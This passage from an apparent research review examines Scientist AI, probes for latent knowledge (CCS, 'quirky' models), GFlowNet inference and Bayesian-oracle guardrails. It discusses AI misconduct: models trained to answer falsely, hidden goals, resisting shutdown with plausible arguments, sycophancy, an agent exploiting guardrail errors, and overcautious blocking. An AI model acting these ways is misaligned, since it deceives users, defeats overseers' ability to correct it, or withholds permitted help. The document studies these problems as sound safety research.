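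This helps only where truth influences what people say. If sources instead assert X with probability 0.8 whether or not it is true, as they might with a national myth, each assertion multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability of X stays at 0.3 after a thousand of them. That is the right answer, but the records contain no information about X, so the Predictor's estimate depends entirely on its prior and on whatever it has learned from other subjects.

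Bengio and colleagues expect truth to matter for most claims, because beliefs are generally caused by the state of the world. They list this as an assumption to test in any real system.

Bengio and colleagues claim a partial solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For harder queries, the answer depends on the probabilities the Predictor assigns to statements the Explainer has written out. A plausible argument that didn't support its conclusion would make these probabilities inconsistent, and the training objective penalises inconsistency. Training should therefore push the network to use openly anything it has inferred and can put into words. They concede that beliefs that can't be put into words could stay in the network's internal activity and never reach the Explainer.

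In the talk, Bengio also offers a guarantee that covers only confident answers. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that, as data and computing power increase, its confident answers will become reliable if it is trained on statements that are certainly true or false. It may still answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, so people could not assume that it had told them everything.

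Bengio and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing the Predictor with the exact posterior. With a margin of 0.1, for example, a failure is a query where the Predictor gives a probability above 0.95 and the posterior is below 0.9, or where the Predictor gives one below 0.05 and the posterior is above 0.1. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the kinds of query it receives, these failures become vanishingly rare, but no finite amount of training eliminates them, and a rare query could still get a confident wrong answer. A hidden deduction that never shows up in the answers doesn't count as a failure.

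Most important questions, such as whether an action will cause harm, are about uncertain events, so a classifier of certain truths can't answer them directly. Bengio's solution is to ask about the probability instead. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false, because the prior and the data determine that probability, even if it isn't settled whether harm will occur. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.02, an estimate of 0.925 confirms the statement.

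Even with this guarantee, a confident answer can be wrong. The guarantee concerns agreement with the posterior for whatever "X is true" means inside the network. If it means "experts accept X", the Predictor could match its target perfectly and still return expert opinion.

### Searching for truth inside existing models

No existing language model has a factual syntax to query, but researchers have looked for something similar in the internal activity of ordinary models. They use a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations without changing the network. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that tries to find a model's representation of truth without telling the probe which answers are right.

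1. The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The model processes both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the last token.
3. They subtract the average activation for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
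4. They fit a probe that turns each set of activations into a probability of being true, choosing the one that minimises the sum below over all the questions.

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second pushes the probe toward confident answers. Without it, the probe could avoid any penalty by giving 0.5 to every answer. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", its penalty is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, its penalty is 0.25.

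Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten sets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt.

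They also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead the model. This did not affect most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. For that model at least, the activations contained information about the right answer that was missing from the output.

The method doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means true. The penalty is the same whether the probe gives every true answer 1 and every false answer 0 or the reverse, just as X and Z predicted the assertions equally well. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the more accurate one, so the evaluation used the correct labels even though the training did not. They describe a way to identify the right reading without labels in principle.

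*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the ambiguity goes much further. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the penalty is zero. Every such property therefore satisfies the consistency condition that was supposed to single out truth. Which property a probe learns depends on what stands out in the activations.

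Their experiments, mostly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, showed how easily something other than the truth can stand out. In two of them, the question was whether a film review was positive.

In one experiment, they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of every unsupervised method on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many CCS probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

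In another experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, introduced as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes learned Alice's opinion and ignored the reviews. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

The third experiment made Alice's view harder to spot. In the examples at the start of the prompt, she sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always mislabeled texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt gave no opinion from her on the test text. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting values, and on texts about companies, almost half of them gave the answer Alice would have given. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right topic.

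Burns and colleagues found that a network's activations often contain information about truth, but Farquhar and colleagues found that negation consistency is not what identifies it. In most of their comparisons, CCS made much the same predictions as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations differ most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a follow-up from the next year, accepts Farquhar and colleagues' diagnosis.

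Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that adding more consistency conditions would solve the problem. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Because a person's beliefs are usually consistent too, a search for consistent variables can find any of them. They describe this argument as speculation about future methods. It applies fairly strongly to Scientist AI, which also relies on consistency among many statements to give its truth variables their meaning. Unlike CCS, however, Scientist AI has measurements, proofs and program outputs written in the same notation as its hypotheses. A person's beliefs would have to agree with all of these to be mistaken for the truth.

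### Models trained to answer wrongly

A probe that has seen some correct labels doesn't face the same ambiguity, but it must generalise from questions people can answer to questions they can't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a specific systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

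The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's contexts, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts, where the model's own output was usually wrong. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one that read the truth from Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, which closes 75% of the gap between them. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best probe closed 89% of the gap.

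| Probe | Uses correct labels? | Gap recovered after training on Alice's easy questions | Gap recovered after training on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | Yes | 75% | Not tested |
| Logistic regression on the prompt alone | Yes | 68% | Not tested |
| CCS | No | 54% | 15% |
| Main direction of difference between opposite answers | No | 54% | 36% |

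The main attraction of unsupervised methods is that researchers can train them on questions nobody can answer, but doing so made them much worse here, as the last column shows.

In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the answer the model was about to give were the same, so the probes could have learned to track either one. When the name changed to Bob, most probes tracked the correct answer, especially in the middle layers of the networks, but some in the later layers tracked the model's output. A probe trained with correct labels for Bob's own contexts could recover 98% of the gap, so a model trained to answer falsely still contained almost all the information about the correct answer.

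This is the best evidence among these studies that a network can represent the truth separately from what it writes, but the setting was favourable. The fine-tuning was light and taught each model a simple rule to apply when it saw a name. The model could already answer correctly, and it still did so for Alice. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76%. A model that learned a falsehood because all its training text repeated it might have no correct answer left for a probe to find, much as Llama came to accept the implanted claim about cakes. Scientist AI would face that situation on any subject where all its training text is wrong.

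Mallen and colleagues also tried the less ambitious task of detecting unusual activity without extracting an answer. They recorded normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything that differed from it. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. A developer could use such a detector to decide when to withhold an answer, but the test only covered a change in behaviour that was marked by a name.

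All these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and none used a model with more than 70 billion parameters. In the Mallen study, results were better with larger models, so these numbers may not hold for current models, which could do better or worse.

### Checks on the factual notation

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of whether a query in factual syntax means what it appears to mean. The table lists these tests, which have no results yet, with examples made up for illustration.

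| Check | Example | What a Predictor should return |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The guidebook said that the bridge opened in 1932" | Different probabilities, with the gap depending on how reliable the guidebook is |
| Paraphrase | "The bridge opened in 1932" and "1932 was the year the bridge opened" | The same probability |
| Translation | The same sentence in French | The same probability |
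| Contradiction | "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge did not open in 1932" | Probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Entailment | "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened before 1940" | A probability for the second at least as high as for the first |
| Unfamiliar subject | A claim about the architect's motives, which the corpus contains only as assertions | A probability that responds to evidence about the motive and not to how often people repeat the claim |

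A minimal pair is two queries that differ in one respect, which here is whether a source appears. In the earlier example, the model should assign a probability of 0.07 to the claim and 0.62 to the next source asserting it. If both came out near 0.62, the model would be treating factual syntax as a record of what people say. Bengio and colleagues also suggest reading samples from the Explainer to see whether the statements it proposes are about the world or only about other statements.

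Researchers have in effect already run paraphrase checks on probes, and the probes often failed. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla questions that exploit common misconceptions, using three versions of the prompt. Adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, whether or not the prompt addressed it to a professor. A probe that tracked truth should have been just as accurate without the instruction.

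Mallen and colleagues rewrote their questions in at least ten different styles and repeated the test on one model, Mistral 7B. CCS went from recovering 67% of the gap to recovering none of it, while the best probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every version with the same question, about whether the statement was factually correct, brought CCS back to 52%. Factual syntax may therefore help, because it is a fixed notation for asking whether something is true.

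Most of the checks could miss a network that treats factual syntax as meaning "the best-informed people believe X". It would give paraphrases and translations the same probability, because people's beliefs don't depend on the language. Its answers would also respect entailment, as an informed person's beliefs do. The contradiction check might catch the error on subjects where nobody has an opinion, since "people believe X" and "people believe not-X" could both have low probabilities that add up to less than 1. It would not catch the error if the network had learned an imagined expert's degree of confidence, which would obey the rules of probability. The minimal pair would also look right, because an expert's opinion differs from what a careless guidebook says.

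A test that distinguishes truth from informed opinion needs claims that informed people got wrong, as a later measurement has shown. That measurement must be missing from the training data, or the Predictor could just repeat it.

### When the meaning of a variable drifts

When an audience member asked Bengio after his talk which part of the research programme would be hardest, he chose this one. He said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of a hidden variable would change during training, although he had arguments that it shouldn't. He suggested tests to check that the variables kept the meaning an ordinary language model would give them.

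Such a test could catch a gross error, such as "the patient recovered" coming to stand for "the patient left hospital". It is less suited to catching the error that matters most here, a drift in the Predictor's variables from what is true towards what is widely accepted. An ordinary language model learned its use of words from what people write, so it may blur the same distinction and could agree with the drifted Predictor on every question.

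The 2026 paper presents the arguments under the name semantic anchoring, the idea that a variable's meaning is fixed by everything the variable has to explain. For example, the variable for "Compound C lowers blood pressure" has to explain what different authors say about the compound in several languages, as well as instrument readings, trial results and whatever follows logically from the claim. A variable with some other meaning might fit part of this evidence, but to fit all of it, the network would have to store exceptions, which would use capacity that the intended meaning would leave free. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the more compact description.

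The argument is strongest where there are many measurements, because they fit only the truth. It is weaker for motives, historical causes and predictions of unprecedented events, where the evidence is mostly testimony. "Informed people believe X" may explain testimony more compactly than X does, since people's statements come from their beliefs and only indirectly from the facts. The probe results are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because Alice's opinion stood out more than the content of the review when both were available.

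Bengio and colleagues accept that anchoring will sometimes be weak, and rely on the Predictor to treat the ambiguity as uncertainty. If one reading of a query about harm is dangerous, that reading should raise the estimated risk and make the guardrail more likely to withhold the answer. They add that isolated errors of meaning are tolerable, because serious harm would require many errors that push in the same direction, and nothing in the training selects for that.

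The first reply assumes that the Predictor's answers would reflect the ambiguity, but a variable that had drifted smoothly during training would give a single confident answer. The second reply works better for scattered mistakes than for shared ones. If factual syntax drifted towards informed opinion, the errors would all be in the same direction, and the guardrail would underestimate the hazards that experts had overlooked, even without any hidden goal.

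## Training a predictor towards a Bayesian posterior

A Predictor's probabilities could be far from what the evidence supports, even if every variable kept its intended meaning. In the Scientist AI design, the right probabilities are a Bayesian posterior. No computer can compute this posterior exactly, so the design needs a training procedure that approximates it. Researchers have built and tested parts of such a procedure on small problems.

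### The target

Bengio and colleagues start from a prior over causal models. A causal model is a program that sets the value of each variable from its causes and some independent randomness. For example, it might set whether a street is wet from whether it rained, whether a pipe burst and a random factor. The prior should be broad, and they suggest one that favours shorter programs. If each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability, a program 10 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 1,024. It becomes the more probable of the two once the data are more than 1,024 times as probable under it as under the rival. When there is little data, the posterior therefore depends largely on the prior.

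If we treat the causal models as rival hypotheses, which simplifies the paper's definition a little, the posterior probability of a statement y in context x is

P_n(y | x) = Σ P₀(W) P(D, x, y | W) / Σ P₀(W) P(D, x | W)

Here W runs over the causal models, P₀ is the prior and D is the fixed dataset of n records. A model has more influence on the answer if it had a higher prior and predicted the records better. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past one, so a forecast uses rules already tested against past records.

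The sums have too many terms to compute. Even if a causal model specifies only which variables cause which, three variables allow 25 arrangements without loops, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. The Predictor is supposed to handle any statement people can write in ordinary language, mathematics or code.

Logical consequences are a further obstacle, because the posterior assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from the data. For example, it gives a probability of 0 or 1 to the claim that a particular 600-digit product of two primes has a prime factor ending in 7, but a Predictor that can't factor the number should give a probability in between. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that the Predictor will recognise every such consequence. Its uncertainty therefore comes from both missing evidence and missing computation, while the posterior's comes only from missing evidence.

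### The loop

Suppose the query is "The town's tap water was contaminated in March", and the context records that a local newspaper reported many residents falling ill that month. A Predictor could answer directly from one pass through the network. For a harder query, it can work with the Explainer:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of unobserved statements, such as "The treatment plant's filter failed in February". It must include the newspaper's own claim that many residents fell ill. It can also propose a structure, such as a chain in which each statement depends on the one before.
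2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the program draws truth values from those probabilities.
3. The Predictor gives the query a probability on the assumption that the drawn values are correct.
4. The program repeats this with other draws and other sets of statements, and returns the average.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example considers only the filter. Suppose the Predictor assigns a 0.3 probability to the filter having failed, a 0.8 probability to contamination if it failed, and a 0.1 probability to contamination if it did not. Together these imply a contamination probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31. If the Predictor's direct answer was 0.5, its probabilities are inconsistent, and training should penalise this. Bengio and colleagues state what the penalty must achieve but give no formula. One simple choice is the squared logarithm of the ratio between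 the two contamination probabilities, which is about 0.23 here and zero when they agree.

The penalty doesn't show which of the four numbers is wrong, and training could remove the contradiction by changing any of them. A Predictor that ignored the dataset and always returned its prior would be consistent, so the objective also has to tie the probabilities to the records. Bengio and colleagues require the objective to be zero at the posterior and positive for every other set of answers, which rules out such a Predictor.

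In training, the Explainer gives the Predictor practice at judging unrecorded causes, much as it does for the truth of people's claims. When the Explainer proposes that the filter's failure caused something that someone recorded, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the filter failed, and it can learn from how well that failure explains the record.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer, which they call a generator, doesn't have to be trustworthy. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover. The argument holds for a perfect Predictor, because the laws of probability give the same average whichever statements the Explainer chooses. This guarantee doesn't extend to an imperfect Predictor, because a poor or biased Explainer could keep choosing statements that the Predictor judges badly.

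Averaging over a limited number of draws can also miss rare dangers. Suppose a hidden fault has a probability of 0.001 and makes an accident 90% likely, while without it the chance of an accident is 0.0001. The correct answer is about 0.001. About 90% of the time, the fault doesn't come up in 100 draws, and the program returns 0.0001, a tenth of the correct figure. In most of the other runs it comes up once, and the answer is about nine times too high. A guardrail would need an Explainer that deliberately looked for dangerous possibilities and a method that weighted them correctly.

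### Epistemic caution

Epistemic caution is Bengio and colleagues' name for the property described in the previous section, that the Predictor is almost never confident where the posterior isn't. For a general margin ρ between 0 and 1, a query is a failure if either of these holds:

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 and P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 and P_n(y | x) > ρ

where Q is the Predictor's answer. Suppose ρ is 0.02 and the Predictor says 0.995 when the posterior is 0.97. The first condition holds, since 0.995 is above 0.99 and 0.97 is below 0.98, so this is a failure even though the two numbers differ by only 0.025.

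Across all values of ρ, the definition reduces to a simple rule. A Predictor that leans towards "true" fails at some margin if the posterior probability of "false" is more than twice the Predictor's. In the example, the Predictor gives "false" a probability of 0.005 and the posterior gives it 0.03, which is six times as much. If the Predictor instead gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and the posterior gives it 0.3, the probabilities of "false" are 0.4 and 0.7. This doesn't count as a failure at any margin, although the Predictor is off by 0.3 and on the wrong side of one half. The definition targets confident errors, which matter most when a guardrail is judging rare harms, so a Predictor could meet it and still be badly inaccurate on uncertain questions.

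The short proof that training makes these failures rare relies mostly on the paper's assumption that differences of any fixed size between the Predictor and the posterior become rare as training continues. The two differ by more than ρ/2 in any failure, so failures become rare too.

"Rare" here means rare among the queries that the Predictor receives in use. If one query in a million produced a confident error and people sent 10 million queries a day, there would be about 10 such errors daily. Someone who deliberately searched for those queries could encounter errors at a much higher rate, and Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries outside the scope of their argument.

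### Learning to sample explanations

The Explainer must find good explanations without listing them all. One candidate method is amortized inference, in which a network learns during training to sample from a posterior, so each later question takes little computation. By contrast, the sampler that Karan and Du used to sharpen a base model repeats its search for every question.

Bengio and colleagues cite Deleu and others (2022), *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, as an early implementation. The paper bears on the search for hidden causes because it concerns posteriors over causal structures, but it deals with graphs rather than statements in ordinary language. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring objects.

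Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied the method to text. Bengio was one of the group. In one of their examples, a story begins "The cat was hungry" and ends with the cat sleepy and no longer hungry, and the model has to supply the middle. "She ate a mouse" fits. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and can't take the ending into account when it writes the middle. If X is the beginning, Z the middle and Y the ending, the distribution they want is

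p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where the sum runs over every possible middle. The model can easily compute the top line for any given middle, but not the sum. They therefore used p(XZY) as the score R and trained a copy of the model to write each middle with a probability proportional to it. The training compares two places, i and j, where the same text could stop. When the copy samples correctly,

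R(text to i) × q(tokens from i to j) × q(stop at j) = R(text to j) × q(stop at i)

where q is the copy's own probability. The penalty is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so the sum over all middles never has to be computed. This is a small, working example of the kind of objective Scientist AI needs, because with enough capacity the penalty can reach zero on every text, and it does so when the copy matches the target distribution.

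The method counts as reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues mostly want to avoid. But Scientist AI's rule is against training signals that depend on the effects of predictions. The score here is a fixed model's probability for a piece of text, so it doesn't depend on what happens when somebody reads it.

In a simple test, Hu and colleagues asked a 6-billion-parameter model for random whole numbers up to 100, and its choices were heavily skewed. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, taught it to give valid numbers but left the skew, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training removed almost all of the skew. The distance from an even spread, on a measure where zero is a perfect match, fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

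They then tested two tasks that benefit from hidden reasoning. In the first, the model wrote ten reasons why a sentence from a film review might be objective or subjective, answered once for each reason, and took a majority vote. In the second, it solved addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The training set contained 50 problems with worked steps and 1,000 with answers only. It included problems with three or four numbers but none with five. Scores are the percentage of correct answers.

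| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 64.3 | Not tested | 71.4 |
| Reviews, 20 labelled examples | 69.1 | Not tested | 81.1 |
| Reviews, 50 labelled examples | 89.7 | Not tested | 87.7 |
| Arithmetic, three numbers | 72.1 | 30.6 | 95.2 |
| Arithmetic, four numbers | 19.6 | 13.7 | 75.4 |
| Arithmetic, five numbers | 12.8 | 5.6 | 40.7 |

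The GFlowNet's largest lead over ordinary fine-tuning was about 56 points, on the four-number problems. On the five-number problems, which were longer than any in training, it led by about 28 points but still got most of them wrong. On the reviews, it led with 10 or 20 examples but not with 50. In a test on filling gaps in five-sentence stories, GPT-4 rated the GFlowNet's sentences at 3.4, compared with 2.7 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting.

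These experiments test two parts of the loop, proposing hidden steps and combining the answers that follow from them. The largest model had 6 billion parameters, though Hu and colleagues expect the conclusions to hold for bigger ones. The hidden steps were passages of text. An ordinary language model scored them by how probable they were as text, and nothing in the setup estimated the probability that a step was true. If people often write a particular faulty argument before an answer, the method would learn to produce that argument. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method improves a model's inference without changing its knowledge, so it doesn't address miscalibration or invented facts.

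*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) comes closer to the Explainer's role in training. It treats a document as the visible result of thinking that its author didn't write down. A model writes plausible versions of the missing thoughts, and the next round of training uses them along with the document. The improved model then writes better thoughts, and the cycle repeats. This kind of alternation is called expectation-maximization. The researchers tested it by continuing a model's pre-training on mathematical text, and report more efficient learning and gains over several rounds.

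This supports the idea that a network learns more from text when it also infers what lies behind the text. Like the GFlowNet experiments, the method fills the gaps with more text and leaves out truth values. Expectation-maximization also normally looks for one set of weights that fits the data well, whereas a posterior spreads probability over all the models that might explain the data.

### A guardrail in a world with 1,024 theories

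A separate experiment, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), skips the learning problem and tests how well a guardrail works when the posterior is available. It uses a simulated game with ten possible actions. A string of ten hidden bits determines the average reward of each action, so there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) theories of how the game works. The agent starts by giving each theory equal probability and updates after each reward. An episode lasts up to 25 moves, but if a reward exceeds a set limit, the game explodes and the episode ends. Pursuing high rewards therefore risks an explosion, much as pursuing profit can conflict with safety.

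Before each move, the guardrail estimates the chance of an explosion and blocks any action that exceeds a threshold. The researchers compared several ways of making the estimate. A small example with made-up numbers shows how they differ. Suppose three theories remain, with the threshold at 0.05:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of an explosion if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 |
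| B | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Averaging over the theories gives 0.009 + 0.0032 + 0.018, or about 0.03, and the guardrail allows the action. A more cautious rule takes the highest estimate from any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a set fraction, α, of the combined probability of that theory and every likelier one. With α at 0.05, only A and B qualify, the highest estimate is 0.04, and the guardrail allows the action. With α at 0.01, C also qualifies and the guardrail blocks the action.

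Over 10,000 episodes, the averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when the threshold was strict, but explosions were frequent when it was looser. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory often failed at a threshold of 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 moves gives a 93% chance of an explosion. The cautious rule blocked almost nothing when α was near 1 and almost everything when α was near 0. In a further test with large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50%.

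The cautious rule is guaranteed to keep the true theory on the plausible list with 95% probability only if α is below 0.05 times that theory's prior probability. In this game the prior is 1/1,024, so α must be below about 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail blocked nearly everything. The real world is more complicated, so the prior for any single correct theory would be far smaller. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with estimating posteriors efficiently and correcting for a learned predictor's mistakes. They also worry that the agent proposing actions could learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

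Their paper also formalizes the difficulty about truth and testimony from the previous section. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data doesn't change the odds between them. A cautious guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories and uses the higher estimate of harm. An averaging guardrail averages the two estimates, weighted by the theories' priors. The 2026 design is an averaging guardrail because it compares the Predictor's overall estimate of harm from releasing an answer with its estimate from withholding it.

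The game tests how to use a posterior. Its 1,024 theories are few enough for a computer to check them all, and the program did not have to learn the posterior. The game involved no Explainer.

### What the accuracy argument assumes

None of these experiments trained one network to assign truth probabilities to statements while another proposed explanations. No run of the full method on language appears to be public, even at small scale.

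The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior, without deriving this from the training method. Reinforcement learning on language models gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Even when researchers know the best solution to an objective, training can settle on a different one, as it did when PPO left the skewed numbers almost as skewed as before. GFlowNets avoided the problem in that test, but the test had only 101 possible answers. Hu and colleagues say that exploring more complicated hidden explanations is still an open problem.

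The guarantees also hold only in two limits. More computation should bring the Predictor closer to the posterior for the data it has, and more data should bring that posterior closer to the best one available from observation. The second limit requires data that are informative about the world's causal structure and a prior that gives some weight to a correct model. Bengio and colleagues concede that with finite resources the error rate need not fall steadily. A larger training run could therefore produce a worse Predictor for a time, which would matter to a developer deciding which version to release.

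They propose to allow for approximation error with safety margins and by abstaining more often. But measuring the error directly requires knowing the posterior, which isn't possible for language. A developer could measure it in an artificial world like the exploding game and hope that the result carries over. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a separate estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates, but that estimator would also need checking.

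### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning an existing model with the Scientist AI objective on contextualized data, the shortcut mentioned earlier, would be the least resource-intensive way to try the whole loop on language. Remark 3.27 of the 2026 paper allows this as a source of comparative evidence but rules it out for the Predictor itself, because the guarantees depend on training with enough contextualized data for the Predictor to learn the intended meanings.

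Such an experiment would be useful for finding practical failures. The Explainer might keep proposing the same few explanations, or the Predictor might become consistent by giving vague answers to everything. Either result would be a warning for training from scratch, and finding it this way would cost much less. The experiment could also show whether the new objective improves accuracy and calibration, if the researchers compared the model with an identical copy given the same amount of ordinary next-token training on the same contextualized data. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra data or the labels.

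Success on false claims would be especially informative. Llama learned to treat the claim that cakes bake at 450°F as true even when every document carried a warning. If the same model still assigned the claim a low probability after training with a truth variable, the objective would have prevented an error that warnings did not, despite an unfavourable starting point. Failure would be harder to interpret, because pre-training on unlabelled text might already have taught the network to treat repetition as evidence.

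The shortcut can't test whether the objective gives factual syntax its meaning, because a pretrained model has already learned what "the bridge opened in 1932" means. It would carry that learning into the new task, along with any confusion between truth and common opinion.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model gives even less evidence about safety. The argument that training rarely produces a dangerous Predictor assumes that training starts from a randomly initialised network, which has no coherent goals, but a pretrained model can already imitate many characters, including malicious ones. If the fine-tuned model behaved well, it might have lost those characters, or it might only have stopped showing them in the contexts tested. The latter happened with some remedies for emergent misalignment, which failed when the right cue appeared.

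## Looking for hidden goals in a predictor

A model that behaves well in tests may still have goals that the tests did not bring out. This matters to both routes because each relies on a predictor that does not choose its outputs for their effects. Researchers can look for hidden goals in the model's statements about itself, the pattern of its errors, or the process that trained it.

### Questions that bring out agentic answers

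The simplest test is to ask the predictor questions that might reveal hidden goals. An appendix to the 2023 conditioning proposal lists such questions, and Hubinger and colleagues call the revealing answers markers of agentic behaviour. The table gives some of them, and its last column explains why a predictor with no goals might give the same answer when it predicts a human author.

| Marker | What the tester does | Why a predictor of people might show it |
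|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Says that people want to shut the model down, and asks what it would do | Most people object to dying |
| Resource acquisition | Asks whether it wants money | Most people do |
| Goal preservation | Says that people will change its goal, and asks what it does about that | People resist attempts to change their values |
| Keeping options open | Asks whether it would accept being disconnected from the internet | People dislike losing access to things |
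| Long horizons | Says that an unhelpful answer now will do a great deal of good later | People accept short-term costs |

Another question on the list tests the predictor itself rather than the character it is writing. The tester says that people will do whatever the model predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model favours simple experiments, whose results are easy to predict, it might be choosing its prediction to improve its own accuracy.

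Hubinger and colleagues wanted researchers to ask these questions only of models that had seen nothing similar outside pre-training, because a developer can train a model to give any answer. They were willing to train on some of the questions and hold back the rest as a check. But they doubted that a model with an underlying tendency towards bad answers would keep giving good ones, even after passing every test.

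*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) contains a more recent version of the shutdown question, in which a user is considering shutting down or replacing an AI system, either the model itself or another tool. A judge marks the answer as misaligned if it uses practical points, such as transition risks or the loss of institutional memory, to resist the shutdown. An aligned answer weighs the decision on its merits and offers to help with the change. This is a more realistic picture of how a capable assistant might resist, but the judge has to infer a motive from an argument that may be sound, since replacing any software carries risks. It would be fairer to ask the same question about an accounting package and count only the extra objections raised when the software is an AI.

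In the comments on the 2023 list, a reader objected that predicting what an agent would say is different from being an agent. The reader argued that if a model were secretly pursuing a goal, its outputs would depart from good prediction in ways that steered events towards that goal, and that the model saying it wants money is weak evidence of this. Hubinger agreed that the markers mostly don't show whether a model is a predictor. He replied that if it is one, they show how agentic the thing it predicts is, which matters because nobody wants a predictor to simulate a malicious agent. He also thought that differences in the markers between training methods were useful evidence.

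The objection suggests a different test, which is to check whether a model's errors favour a particular goal. A model with a hidden goal of gaining computing power might consistently overestimate the benefits of new data centres and underestimate their costs, whereas ordinary errors would go in both directions. A tester would have to know the right answers to see this pattern.

### Base models and post-trained models

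To compare training methods, researchers need to ask a base model and a post-trained one the same questions. The best-known early results come from Perez and others (2022) at Anthropic. Before any RLHF, models of 22 and 52 billion parameters gave answers expressing a wish for self-preservation about 60% of the time, while smaller models stayed near 50%. The larger models also strongly tended to agree with the user's stated view (sycophancy). On the face of it, pre-training alone produced both tendencies.

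OpenAI's base models gave different results on sycophancy. According to *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, an older base model, davinci, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and a newer one, davinci-002, did so 53.5% of the time, where 50% means no tendency either way. Changing the end of the prompt moved these figures to 56.7% and 52.6%. Someone with access to GPT-4's base model also reported 56.7%, from 1,000 questions.

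OpenAI's post-trained models behaved very differently. In an earlier run on questions about language-processing research, three base models agreed with the user between 48% and 57% of the time, while text-davinci-002 agreed 95% of the time and text-davinci-003 93%. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning but used only supervised training on good examples for text-davinci-002, so sycophancy doesn't require reinforcement learning.

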